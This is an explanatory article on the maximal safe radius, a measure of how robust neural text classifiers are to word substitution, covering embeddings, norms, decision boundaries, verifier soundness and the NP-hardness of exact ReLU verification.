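# The maximal safe radius: measuring how robust a text classifier is to word substitution

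## How does a neural network classify a text, and what does swapping a word do to it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one category from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sport" or "science and technology" for a news item. Many text classifiers are neural networks, functions that turn numbers into other numbers through a long chain of simple steps. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in those steps. The resulting networks can be fragile, in that replacing one word with a near equivalent sometimes changes the category even though a person would see no reason for the change. The maximal safe radius is one measure of this fragility. It is roughly how far the numbers that represent a text can move before the category changes. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues took the measure from work on images and applied it to word substitution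 in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020). The example here is one of their test cases.

### From words to a label

The example is a seven-word review, "this is art paying homage to art", from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short film reviews with sentiment labels.

A neural network computes only with numbers, so an embedding first maps each word in a finite vocabulary to a vector of real numbers. For this review, La Malfa and colleagues used GloVe, a public set of word vectors built from statistics on which words occur together. The version they used gives each of 400,003 words a vector of 50 numbers, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both occurrences of "art" in the review get the same 50 numbers.

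The word vectors are then joined end to end, in the order of the text, into one input vector. La Malfa and colleagues capped SST reviews at 25 words and padded shorter ones to that length, so each input vector has 25 × 50 = 1,250 numbers. The seven real words account for 350 of them.

The network computes one score for each class from this input, and the label is the class with the highest score. If the scores are 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", the label is "positive". A last step called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities, here about 0.82 and 0.18, but it keeps their order and so never changes the label. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, here 1.5. To check whether a changed text keeps its label, we compute this difference from the new scores, still using the class predicted for the original text as the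 predicted class. If the result is positive, the label is unchanged. If it is negative, another class now has a higher score.

The network produces scores for any 1,250 numbers, whether or not they represent real words. The vocabulary is only 400,003 points in a continuous 50-dimensional space, so almost none of that space corresponds to a word. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out that every point in the space of pixel values corresponds to a valid image, whereas usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a region of an embedding space map back to valid sentences. A guarantee about a whole region therefore covers every word swap that lands inside it, along with infinitely many inputs that don't correspond to any text.

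### Distance between two texts

Once texts are vectors, we can measure the distance between them, and two measures matter here. The L2 norm gives the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The L-infinity norm gives the largest difference in any single coordinate.

In an invented embedding with two coordinates instead of 50, "art" is at (0.2, 0.5) and "graffiti" is at (0.5, 0.9). The coordinates differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the L2 distance between the words is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. If both occurrences of "art" become "graffiti", the long input vector changes in four places, by 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The L2 distance rises to about 0.71 because it combines the changes from both words, while the L-infinity distance stays at 0.4 because it is the largest change in any one coordinate.

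The choice of norm also determines the shape of a neighbourhood. In two dimensions, the points within L2 distance 0.1 of "art" form a disc, and the points within L-infinity distance 0.1 form a square with sides of 0.2. Neither norm guarantees that words with nearby vectors have similar meanings.

### Two kinds of network

A network turns the input vector into scores by alternating weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero, so 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 0. Without nonlinear functions, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum.

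A convolutional network passes small filters along the text. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) set the standard design for sentences. In this design, each filter computes a weighted sum over a window of a few neighbouring words, applies a nonlinear function, and moves on to the next window. The network keeps only the largest output of each filter and computes the class scores from those.

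A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes words one at a time and carries two vectors from each word to the next: a cell state, which works as a memory, and a hidden state, which is the output at each step. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) describes the new cell state as the old one multiplied by a "forget gate", plus new material multiplied by an "input gate", with an "output gate" scaling what passes into the hidden state. The gates depend on the current word and the previous hidden state, so changing the first word can affect every later step. By contrast, in the first layer of a convolutional network, changing a word affects only the windows that contain it.

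La Malfa and colleagues trained a plain three-layer convolutional network with 150 filters in its first layer and a plain LSTM with 256 units per gate. They did not tune either network for a particular task because they wanted to measure the robustness of baseline models.

### What one swapped word does

A convolutional network correctly labelled "this is art paying homage to art" as positive. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the label to negative.

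Swapping one word replaces 50 numbers in the input vector and leaves the other 1,200 unchanged. The two-coordinate embedding shows how this can be enough to change the label. Suppose the swapped word has coordinates a and b and, with every other word fixed, the margin is 0.6 − ReLU(2a + b − 0.5). For "art", the expression in brackets is 0.4 and the margin is 0.2, so the label is "positive". For "graffiti", the expression is 1.4 and the margin is −0.8, so the label flips. On the straight line from "art" to "graffiti", the margin reaches zero a fifth of the way along, at (0.26, 0.58), which is not the embedding of any word.

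An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it the same way. How well the "graffiti" case fits this definition depends on which "art" La Malfa and colleagues replaced, which they do not specify. "This is art paying homage to graffiti" is still plainly praise, but "This is graffiti paying homage to art" could pass for a put-down. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a clearer example of the desired behavior, in which a classifier should label both "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable" as positive.

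Bouri and colleagues sort attacks on text into those that change characters, whole sentences or words. A spelling corrector can undo some character changes, and paraphrasing a whole sentence often changes its meaning. Word substitutions usually preserve grammar and meaning, so they are hard for people to notice and hard to defend against.

Recent large language models share this problem with the small networks from 2020. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark questions with synonyms, then tested 23 large language models on the rewritten questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points on average, compared with 1.64 points when they rearranged the syntax and kept the words. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Some of the drop probably occurred because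 the rewriting damaged questions. In one published example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities". The experiment measured the average effect of one rewording on question answering, whereas in the "graffiti" case La Malfa and colleagues searched for the specific word that would break a particular prediction.

### Testing and verification

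Such a search tests the network on one input at a time, and a single changed label shows that the text is not robust. Finding no changed label proves the text robust only if the search has covered every allowed variant. The seven-word review has about 2.8 million variants that differ in one word (7 × 400,002), and a computer can test them all. If every word may change at once, there are about 1.6 × 10³⁹ variants, which is too many to test. Lists of permitted synonyms reduce the number, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text. A region of the embedding space contains infinitely many points, so testing can never cover all of them.

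Verification replaces the runs with a proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts testing a single input with proving a result for all inputs in a stated region at once. In the small example above, every point within L-infinity distance 0.05 of "art" has a at most 0.25 and b at most 0.55. Then 2a + b − 0.5 is at most 0.55, so the margin is at least 0.05 and the label is "positive" throughout the square.

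At distance 0.1 the same claim is false. The point (0.3, 0.6) has a margin of −0.1 and is a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property. The margin is negative in only one sixteenth of that larger square, so ten tests at random points would find no counterexample about half the time.

Programs that carry out such proofs are called verifiers, and for networks of realistic size they do not always reach a conclusion. They may return "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two properties by which researchers classify them:

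- A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns "true", the property really holds.
- A verifier is complete if it returns "true" in every case where the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues note that an ordinary search for adversarial examples is also complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, since it can't find an adversarial example where none exists. It is not sound, because it can miss real ones.

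A verifier must be sound to give a guarantee. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, because the range they compute for each score is certain to contain it but may be wider than necessary. In an example from Albarghouthi, the label is certain if one class scores between 0.1 and 0.2 everywhere in the region and the other between 0.3 and 0.4. If the second range is 0.15 to 0.4, the two overlap, and the verifier cannot determine whether the label changes somewhere in the region or the ranges are just too wide. The only safe result is then "unknown", which is not evidence of a failure.

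Even a sound verifier's proof about a classifier's label applies, strictly, only to the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, whereas computers round. In double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks whose behaviour changes with the hardware or the order of operations. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks as deployed. The networks were designed to cause this failure, so the result does not suggest that ordinary classifiers often break their guarantees.

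## What is the maximal safe radius, and why is it the distance to the decision boundary?

In the two-coordinate example, every point within L-infinity distance 0.05 of "art" kept the label "positive", but the square at distance 0.1 contained negative points. If we gradually widen the smaller square, it stays free of negative points until it extends 1/15, or about 0.067, from "art", and every wider square contains some. This distance of 1/15 is the maximal safe radius of the review when only this one word may change.

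### The definition

La Malfa and colleagues define the radius for a given network, embedded text, norm and index set. The index set lists the positions of the words that may change. In "this is art paying homage to art", the index set {3, 7} lets both occurrences of "art" change. These account for 100 of the 1,250 input numbers, and the other 1,150 stay fixed.

Write x for the embedded text and I for the index set. The ball of size ε around x contains every input x′ that satisfies three conditions:

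- At every position outside I, x′ has the same word vector as x.
- The distance between x and x′ over the positions in I is at most ε.
- Every number in x′ lies between 0 and 1.

The last condition cuts the ball to the unit box, which is the range of the rescaled word vectors. A size ε is safe if every point in the ball has the same label as x. The maximal safe radius is the supremum of the safe sizes, meaning the smallest number that no safe size exceeds:

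r = sup { ε ≥ 0 : label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ in the ball of size ε }

The maximal safe radius depends on the norm, so a radius means little unless we know which norm was used. For "art" in the two-coordinate example, it is 0.067 in the L-infinity norm and 0.089 in the L2 norm. The L2 radius is always at least as large as the L-infinity radius, because the L2 distance between two points is never less than the L-infinity distance. With n free coordinates it is at most √n times as large, so for a single word with 50 coordinates the two radii can differ by a factor of up to about 7.

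### Where the measure comes from

The name comes from image classification. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defined the "maximum safe radius" of an image as the distance to the nearest adversarial example of a chosen wrong class, within a search limit fixed in advance. In one example, a change of L2 distance 0.88 turned the output of a traffic network from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", so the radius of that image is at most 0.88. For text, La Malfa and colleagues dropped the target class and the search limit. They added the index set because a word substitution replaces some word vectors entirely and leaves the others unchanged.

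Wu and colleagues define the maximal safe radius as the distance to the nearest point with a different label, and La Malfa and colleagues define it as the size of the largest safe ball. The two definitions agree because, if the nearest label change is at distance r, every ball smaller than r is safe and every ball larger than r contains a change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the distance definition under the name "minimum adversarial distortion". Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, called it "pointwise robustness" and traced the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples.

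*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this quantity the "robustness radius", and *RAT* (2025) calls it the "robust radius". In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), "safe radius", without "maximal", is a number of replaced words. A safe radius of 2 means that no two permitted substitutions change the label, however far apart the word vectors are.

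### Adding positions to the index set

Letting more positions change can lower the radius but never raise it. Suppose the index set J contains all of I and some further positions. Every point in the ball for I also lies in the ball of the same size for J, because the extra positions are unchanged and add nothing to the distance. So if the ball for J is safe, the ball for I is too, which means the radius for J is at most the radius for I. The radius for a whole text is therefore at most the smallest radius of any single word in it.

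The whole-text radius can be much smaller than that, because small changes at many positions add up. Suppose a classifier is linear and depends equally strongly on each of 25 words. Letting all 25 change instead of only one divides the L-infinity radius by 25 and the L2 radius by 5.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a similar square-root law in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) for linear classifiers when the free directions are random. With m free dimensions out of d, the L2 distance to a label change is about √(d/m) times the distance with every dimension free. Changing only one word out of 25 leaves 50 of 1,250 dimensions free, which again gives a factor of 5. But word positions are not random directions. If a network relies almost entirely on one key word, the radius for that word alone is close to the radius for the whole text.

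### The proof that the two distances are equal

A point is on the decision boundary if there are points with a different label arbitrarily close to it. For a given text and index set, we count only allowed points, which lie in the box and match the text at every fixed position. An allowed point is "changed" if its label differs from that of x. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest changed point. (If there is no nearest one, r is the distance that changed points approach but never reach.) We now prove that the distance from x to the boundary is also r.

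**The boundary is no farther away than r.** Consider the straight line from x to any changed point z. Every point on the line is allowed, because the fixed positions are the same in x and z and so stay constant along the line, and every other value lies between two numbers in the range 0 to 1 and so is also in that range. The distance from x grows steadily along the line, so no point on it is farther from x than z is. The label at z differs from the label at x, so the initial stretch with the original label ends at some point p. Points with the original label and points with a different one both lie arbitrarily close to p, counting p itself, so p is on the boundary. Every changed point therefore has a boundary point at least as near to x.

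**The boundary is no nearer than r.** If a boundary point p has a different label from x, it is itself a changed point, so it lies at least r from x. If p has the same label as x, there are changed points arbitrarily close to p. These all lie at least r from x, so p does too.

In the two-coordinate example, the line from "art" to "graffiti" crosses the decision boundary at an L-infinity distance of 0.08 from "art". The nearest boundary point is in a slightly different direction, at about (0.267, 0.567). Its distance from "art" is 0.067, which is the maximal safe radius.

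Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, derive the same result for any norm from the fact that a point outside a set is as far from the set as from the set's boundary. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, describe robustness at a point as "nothing but the distance to its closest decision boundary".

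The proof requires a space in which we can draw a line between any two allowed points, though the scores need not vary smoothly. Real texts do not form such a space. Each embedded text is an isolated point, with no others arbitrarily close to it, so the decision boundary among real texts alone is empty even though their labels differ. The distance to the boundary is meaningful for text only because the network also assigns labels to the vectors between words.

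The radius shrinks towards zero near the boundary. As *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* points out, this means that only a classifier that gives every input the same label can have a positive minimum radius across the whole space. But there are only finitely many texts of limited length, so a useful text classifier could in principle have a positive minimum radius across all of them.

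### Ties, and texts with no boundary

La Malfa and colleagues use "largest ε" in their definition, while the formula above uses a supremum. Whether a largest safe size exists depends on how we treat ties, the points where two classes share the highest score. In the "art" example, the margin is zero at one corner of the square of size 1/15. If a tie keeps the original label, this square is safe, and 1/15 is the largest safe size. If a tie counts as a change, this square is not safe but every smaller one is, so there is no largest safe size, just as there is no largest number below 1. The supremum is 1/15 in both cases.

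Fawzi and colleagues count a tie as a change, as do Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. A search program also has to handle ties. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) searched for a small displacement that changes the label. Their method often stopped exactly on the boundary, so they multiplied the final displacement by 1.02 to cross it.

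The treatment of ties can change the value of the radius when two classes' scores become equal but neither class overtakes the other. Suppose the margin at distance u from a text is |u − 0.2| in every direction. The two classes tie at distance 0.2, and the original class leads at every other distance. The radius is 0.2 if a tie counts as a label change, but if a tie keeps the original label, the label never changes.

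*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where the two highest scores are equal, so the points at distance 0.2 belong to it whether or not the label changes there. The distance to this boundary can therefore be shorter than the distance to the nearest label change. The two distances are sure to match only if ties count as label changes or if the top two scores always switch order where they meet.

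The ball stops growing once it fills the allowed part of the box, so when no point there has a different label, every size ε is safe and the supremum is infinite. In the similar case where an image has no adversarial example within the search limit, Wu and colleagues set the radius slightly above that limit.

La Malfa and colleagues suggest measuring the robustness of a whole network by averaging the radius over many texts, but one text with an infinite radius would make the average infinite unless we cap the radius. Bastani and colleagues instead set a threshold and report the share of inputs whose radius is at or below it, along with the average radius among those inputs.

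The average radius can also move in the opposite direction from the smallest one. When Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the smallest radius in the data kept rising while the average fell.

### The radius of a linear classifier

If each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and we ignore the box, we can compute the radius directly. For two classes, let g be the margin at x, let w be the weights of the predicted class minus those of the other class, and let w_I be the part of w at the positions in the index set. If we displace the free coordinates by δ, the margin becomes g + w_I·δ, where w_I·δ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

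How far a displacement of a given length can lower this sum depends on the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard definition, in which the dual norm of w_I is the largest value of |w_I·δ| over all displacements of length at most 1. When we measure displacements in the L-infinity norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The L2 norm is its own dual. A displacement of length ε can therefore lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm, and some displacement achieves exactly that. The margin first reaches zero at

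r = g / (dual norm of w_I)

In the two-coordinate example, the ReLU is active near "art", so the margin is linear there, with weights −2 and −1. The margin at "art" is 0.2. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute weights gives the L-infinity radius, 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067, and dividing it by the weights' L2 norm gives the L2 radius, 0.2/√5 ≈ 0.089.

With more than two classes, we apply the formula to each rival class and take the smallest result, as Hein and Andriushchenko do. The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose it trails by 0.2 and its dual norm is 0.5, so its boundary is 0.4 away. Another class trails by 0.6, but its dual norm is 3, so its boundary is 0.2 away. To save time, Bastani and colleagues searched only for changes to the second-highest class, and they would have missed the nearer boundary in a case like this.

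The formula also explains why a large margin does not by itself make a text robust. If we multiply all weights and constants by 10, the margin grows tenfold and so does the dual norm, and the radius stays the same. (Some authors, including Wu and Yu, use the word "margin" for the distance to the boundary, which is a different quantity from the score difference here.)

The box can only increase the radius, because it removes possible displacements. For a linear classifier, the formula without the box therefore gives a lower bound on the radius. Suppose that, in the "art" example, the first coordinate could rise by only 0.02 before it reached the edge of the box. The second coordinate would then have to rise by 0.16 to bring the margin to zero, and the L-infinity radius would grow from 0.067 to 0.16.

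ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Etmann and colleagues show that the L2 version of the formula stays exact for such a network, using the weights of the piece that contains the input, as long as that piece extends at least as far as the radius. They add that in practice the piece usually does not extend that far.

### An example with two ReLUs

A slightly larger network shows what happens when several linear pieces meet. A word has the vector (0.5, 0.5), and it is the only word that may change. We displace it by (s, t). The positive score is always 0.6, and the negative score is

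ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t)

Without any displacement, the negative score is 0 and the margin is 0.6, so the label is "positive". There are three cases:

- Where s is at least |t|, neither ReLU has a negative input, and the negative score is (s + t) + (s − t) = 2s.
- Where |t| is greater than |s|, exactly one ReLU is active, and the negative score is s + |t|.
- Where s is at most −|t|, both ReLUs return zero, and so does the negative score.

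In the square of size ε, neither s nor |t| exceeds ε, so the negative score is at most 2ε. For ε below 0.3, the negative score is therefore less than 0.6, and the label is "positive" throughout the square. For any ε above 0.3, the displacement (ε, 0) gives a negative score of 2ε, which is more than 0.6. The exact L-infinity radius is therefore 0.3. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately may prove only a smaller radius.

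The nearest boundary points fill the right side of the square of size 0.3, from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8). Past those corners the boundary bends left and meets the edge of the box at (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The L2 radius is also 0.3, but only one boundary point, (0.8, 0.5), lies at that distance.

The linear formula fails for a word at (0.4, 0.5) in the same network. The negative score is constant at zero around this word, so all the weights of the local piece are zero and the formula gives an infinite radius. But this piece extends only 0.05 from the word. The true L-infinity radius is 0.35, the distance to the nearest boundary points at (0.75, 0.85) and (0.75, 0.15).

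### The word-only radius

These boundary points don't have to be words. If we care only about actual substitutions, the natural quantity is the word-only radius, which is the distance to the nearest text that has a different label, uses only vocabulary words, and differs from the original only at positions in the index set.

The word-only radius is never smaller than the maximal safe radius. Every differently labelled text of this kind lies in the box and matches the original at the fixed positions, so it is one of the changed points in the proof above. The maximal safe radius is the smallest distance to any changed point, while the word-only radius is the smallest distance to only a few of them.

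Suppose that the vocabulary in the two-ReLU example has three words besides the one at (0.5, 0.5).

| Word vector | L-infinity distance | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | positive |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | positive |
| (0.95, 0.6) | 0.45 | −0.3 | negative |

The word-only radius is 0.45, which is 1.5 times the maximal safe radius of 0.3. The second word lies outside the safe ball but keeps the label, so a substitution beyond the maximal safe radius does not necessarily change the label. If we delete the third word from the vocabulary, no substitution changes the label and the word-only radius becomes infinite. If we add a word at (0.81, 0.5), the word-only radius drops to 0.31. The maximal safe radius stays at 0.3 in both cases because it depends on the network and the position of the original text, not on which other vectors are words.

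La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) compare the same two ideas in *The King is Naked*. They show that a network that keeps its label on a whole ball of vectors also keeps it on every real text in the ball, but that the converse is generally false. They conclude that the continuous version is poorly suited to language. A small region with a different label can stop the safe ball from growing even if it contains no words and every word farther out would leave the label unchanged. This is a good reason not to treat a small radius as evidence that some word swap will change the label, but the guarantee still holds for substitutions inside the ball.

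However, the ball may contain no substitutions at all. *Bounded Reachability &amp; Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares a small text classifier's certified L-infinity radius of 0.0001 with distances between word vectors in a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. The radius was well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one character missing, so a typical typo would fall outside the ball. This comparison slightly understates the certificate, which covers changes to every position in the text at once, whereas a typo changes only one. The exact radius may also be larger than the certified one.

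Testing every variant gives the word-only radius exactly but, as with the seven-word review, that is practical only when few positions are free.

### The network's boundary and a reader's

The decision boundary here separates the labels that the network produces. A human reader might draw the line between positive and negative reviews somewhere else. Papers use the term differently. In a diagram, Wu and colleagues call the boundary the network has learned the "classification boundary" and the correct one the "decision boundary", whereas La Malfa and colleagues use "decision boundary" for the network's own. Wu and colleagues note that adversarial examples tend to lie where the learned and correct boundaries diverge.

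The reader's line is also harder to define for text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska imagine an ideal judge, the Oracle, that labels every suitable text correctly and rejects the rest, such as a recipe submitted as a film review. But the Oracle can only label texts. If no word has the vector (0.8, 0.5), nobody can say whether that point should be positive or negative, so the reader's line exists only among the points that represent real words.

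The radius is defined by the network's label, so a misclassified text has one too, and it can be large. Etmann and colleagues consider this an advantage because we can estimate the radius without knowing the correct label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) instead measures the distance to the nearest point whose label differs from the correct one, so a misclassified input has a radius of zero. The experiments in *RAT* use the network's label, and misclassified inputs tended to have smaller radii than correctly classified ones. The method uses a small radius as a warning that the label may be wrong.

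A larger radius is not always better. A network that labels every review "positive" has an infinite radius at every text, but is useless. In "the movie was good", replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label, but La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that embeddings often place these two words close together. If the safe ball around the review includes "bad", the network will misclassify the altered review. Hein and Andriushchenko found a more welcome result with images. For some of their more robust classifiers, the smallest change that altered the network's label was so large that it also changed the correct label.

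## Why can the exact radius not be computed for realistic networks?

We found the radius of 0.3 in the two-ReLU example by working through three cases on paper. In principle the same method works for every ReLU network, but each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, and no known method avoids such rapid growth on every network.

### From a distance to yes/no questions

Verifiers usually check whether a ball of size ε around the text is safe, meaning that every point in it has the same label as the text. If a ball is safe, so is every smaller one, so we can narrow down the radius by binary search. In the two-ReLU example, the point (1, 0.5) has a different label and lies at distance 0.5, so the radius is between 0 and 0.5. The midpoint, 0.25, is safe. The next midpoint, 0.375, is not safe, and neither is 0.3125, but 0.28125 is. After these four checks, the radius is between 0.28125 and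 0.3125, and each further check halves the interval.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes this search as the typical way to find the radius. Points in the unit box are at most 1 apart in the L-infinity norm, so 20 questions locate any finite radius to within a millionth.

Conversely, anyone who knows the exact radius can answer the yes/no question for any ε by comparing ε with the radius. The two tasks are therefore about equally hard, and theoretical work focuses on the yes/no question.

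### NP-completeness

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithms. This question, the P versus NP problem, was still open in November 2026, according to the theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

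The standard reference for neural networks is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which states that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Searching for a label change in an L-infinity ball is a problem of this form, because the ball is a box, which linear conditions on the inputs can describe, and "this other class has the higher score" is a linear condition on the outputs.

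The natural certificate for an "unsafe" answer is a point with a different label, since we can check it by running the network. But a certificate must also be short, and the point's coordinates could have infinitely many digits. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives the usual remedy of guessing which ReLUs are active at the point. The network is then linear, so finding such a point becomes a linear program, the task of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Efficient algorithms for linear programs return points with a manageable number of digits. A "safe" answer has no obvious short certificate because it covers infinitely many points.

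The hardness half of the proof by Katz and colleagues has a gap. They translate a logic formula into a network whose inputs should all be close to 0 or 1, but the condition meant to enforce this also allows ½. With every input at ½, their network accepts any formula, even a contradictory one. A small change to the condition repairs the proof, and a newer construction avoids the problem.

### A logic formula written as a network

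*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives the newer construction, which starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", each with three literals (variables or their negations). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a variable's input is x, the literal "A" has the value x and "not A" has the value 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values p, q and r adds the following to the output:

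⅔ × [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

We can check one clause by hand when every input is 0 or 1.

| True literals | First three ReLUs, times ⅔ | Fourth ReLU | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The fourth ReLU removes the surplus when more than one literal is true, so each true clause adds exactly ⅓ to the output and each false clause adds nothing. The output is therefore a third of the number of true clauses.

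The verification question also covers all the inputs between 0 and 1, and we need to know that none of them gives a higher output. Let d be the distance from a variable's input to the nearer of 0 and 1. For a literal with value p, the term ⅔ × ReLU(p − ½) always equals (p − d)/3. If p is at least ½, then d = 1 − p and both expressions are (2p − 1)/3. If p is below ½, then d = p and both are zero. Write M for the mean of the three literal values and D for the sum of their three distances. The first three ReLUs then add M − D/3, and the fourth cuts M down to ⅓ whenever it is larger, so

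clause total = min(M, ⅓) − D/3

Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. A clause that is true after rounding had a total of at most ⅓ before, because D is never negative. In a clause that is false after rounding, every literal value was at most ½ and so equal to its own distance d. Then M = D/3, and the total was at most zero. The maximum over the whole box therefore occurs at a corner. For a formula with m clauses, it is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not.

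To turn this into a question about the radius, we build a two-class classifier. The score for "negative" is the network's output, and the score for "positive" is a constant between (m − 1)/3 and m/3, say m/3 − 1/6. At the centre of the box, where every input is ½, each clause adds −1/6, so the output is −m/6 and the label is "positive". The L-infinity ball of size ½ around the centre fills the box.

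- If the formula is satisfiable, the output reaches m/3 at some corner, so the label there is "negative". Moving every input a distance t inwards from that corner lowers each clause total by t, and the two scores become equal when t = 1/(6m). No point closer to the centre does better, because every point within ½ − t of the centre has D of at least 3t in each clause. The radius is exactly ½ − 1/(6m).
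- If the formula is not satisfiable, the output never reaches the constant. The whole box is "positive", and the radius is infinite.

The radius is thus below ½ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same holds for any other constant between (m − 1)/3 and m/3, although the value of the finite radius changes.

Soltanalian's experiments show this jump with two small formulas, each encoded in a network of only 32 ReLUs. Three variables give eight possible three-literal clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. If the formula contains all eight, every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum output is 7/3. With the constant at 2.5, the radius is infinite. Replacing one clause with a copy of another makes the formula satisfiable, which raises the maximum to 8/3 and reduces the radius to about 0.479.

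The network for m clauses needs 4m ReLUs and can be built quickly, so an efficient algorithm for the radius would also solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, efficiently. The proof applies to text as well as images, since the inputs can be the free coordinates of an embedded text whose word vectors lie in the middle of the box. The proof also doesn't depend on the edges of the box, since Wurm gives a different clause network, with two hidden layers, in which no real input of any size does better than the corner it rounds to.

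### Splitting on signs

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can exactly verify every ReLU network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify, and training doesn't normally produce networks that encode logic formulas. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks and lists features that could make exact verification efficient, such as a fixed number of inputs or a limit on how many ReLUs can change sign within the region.

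Exact solvers reduce the problem to linear programs. In the two-ReLU example, the negative score ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t) has to stay below 0.6. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which gives four cases. In each case the negative score is linear, so a linear program can find its maximum over the square of size ε.

| ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(s − t) | Negative score | Maximum over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
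| active | active | 2s | 2ε |
| active | inactive | s + t | 2ε |
| inactive | active | s − t | 2ε |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

For ε = 0.25 no maximum exceeds 0.5, so the square is safe. For ε = 0.35 the maximum in the first case is 0.7, at the displacement (0.35, 0), which is a counterexample. We can also skip the binary search and compute, for each case, the smallest ε at which the negative score reaches 0.6. This is 0.3 in each of the first three cases, and in the last case the score never reaches 0.6. The exact radius is the smallest of these values, 0.3.

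A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs this is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a usable solver must avoid checking most of them. Some ReLUs need no split because their input keeps the same sign throughout the ball. For instance, both ReLUs stay inactive up to a distance of 0.05 from the word at (0.4, 0.5), so a ball smaller than that needs only one linear program. Larger balls contain more sign changes, so checking a ball near the true radius tends to be harder than checking a tiny one.

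Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

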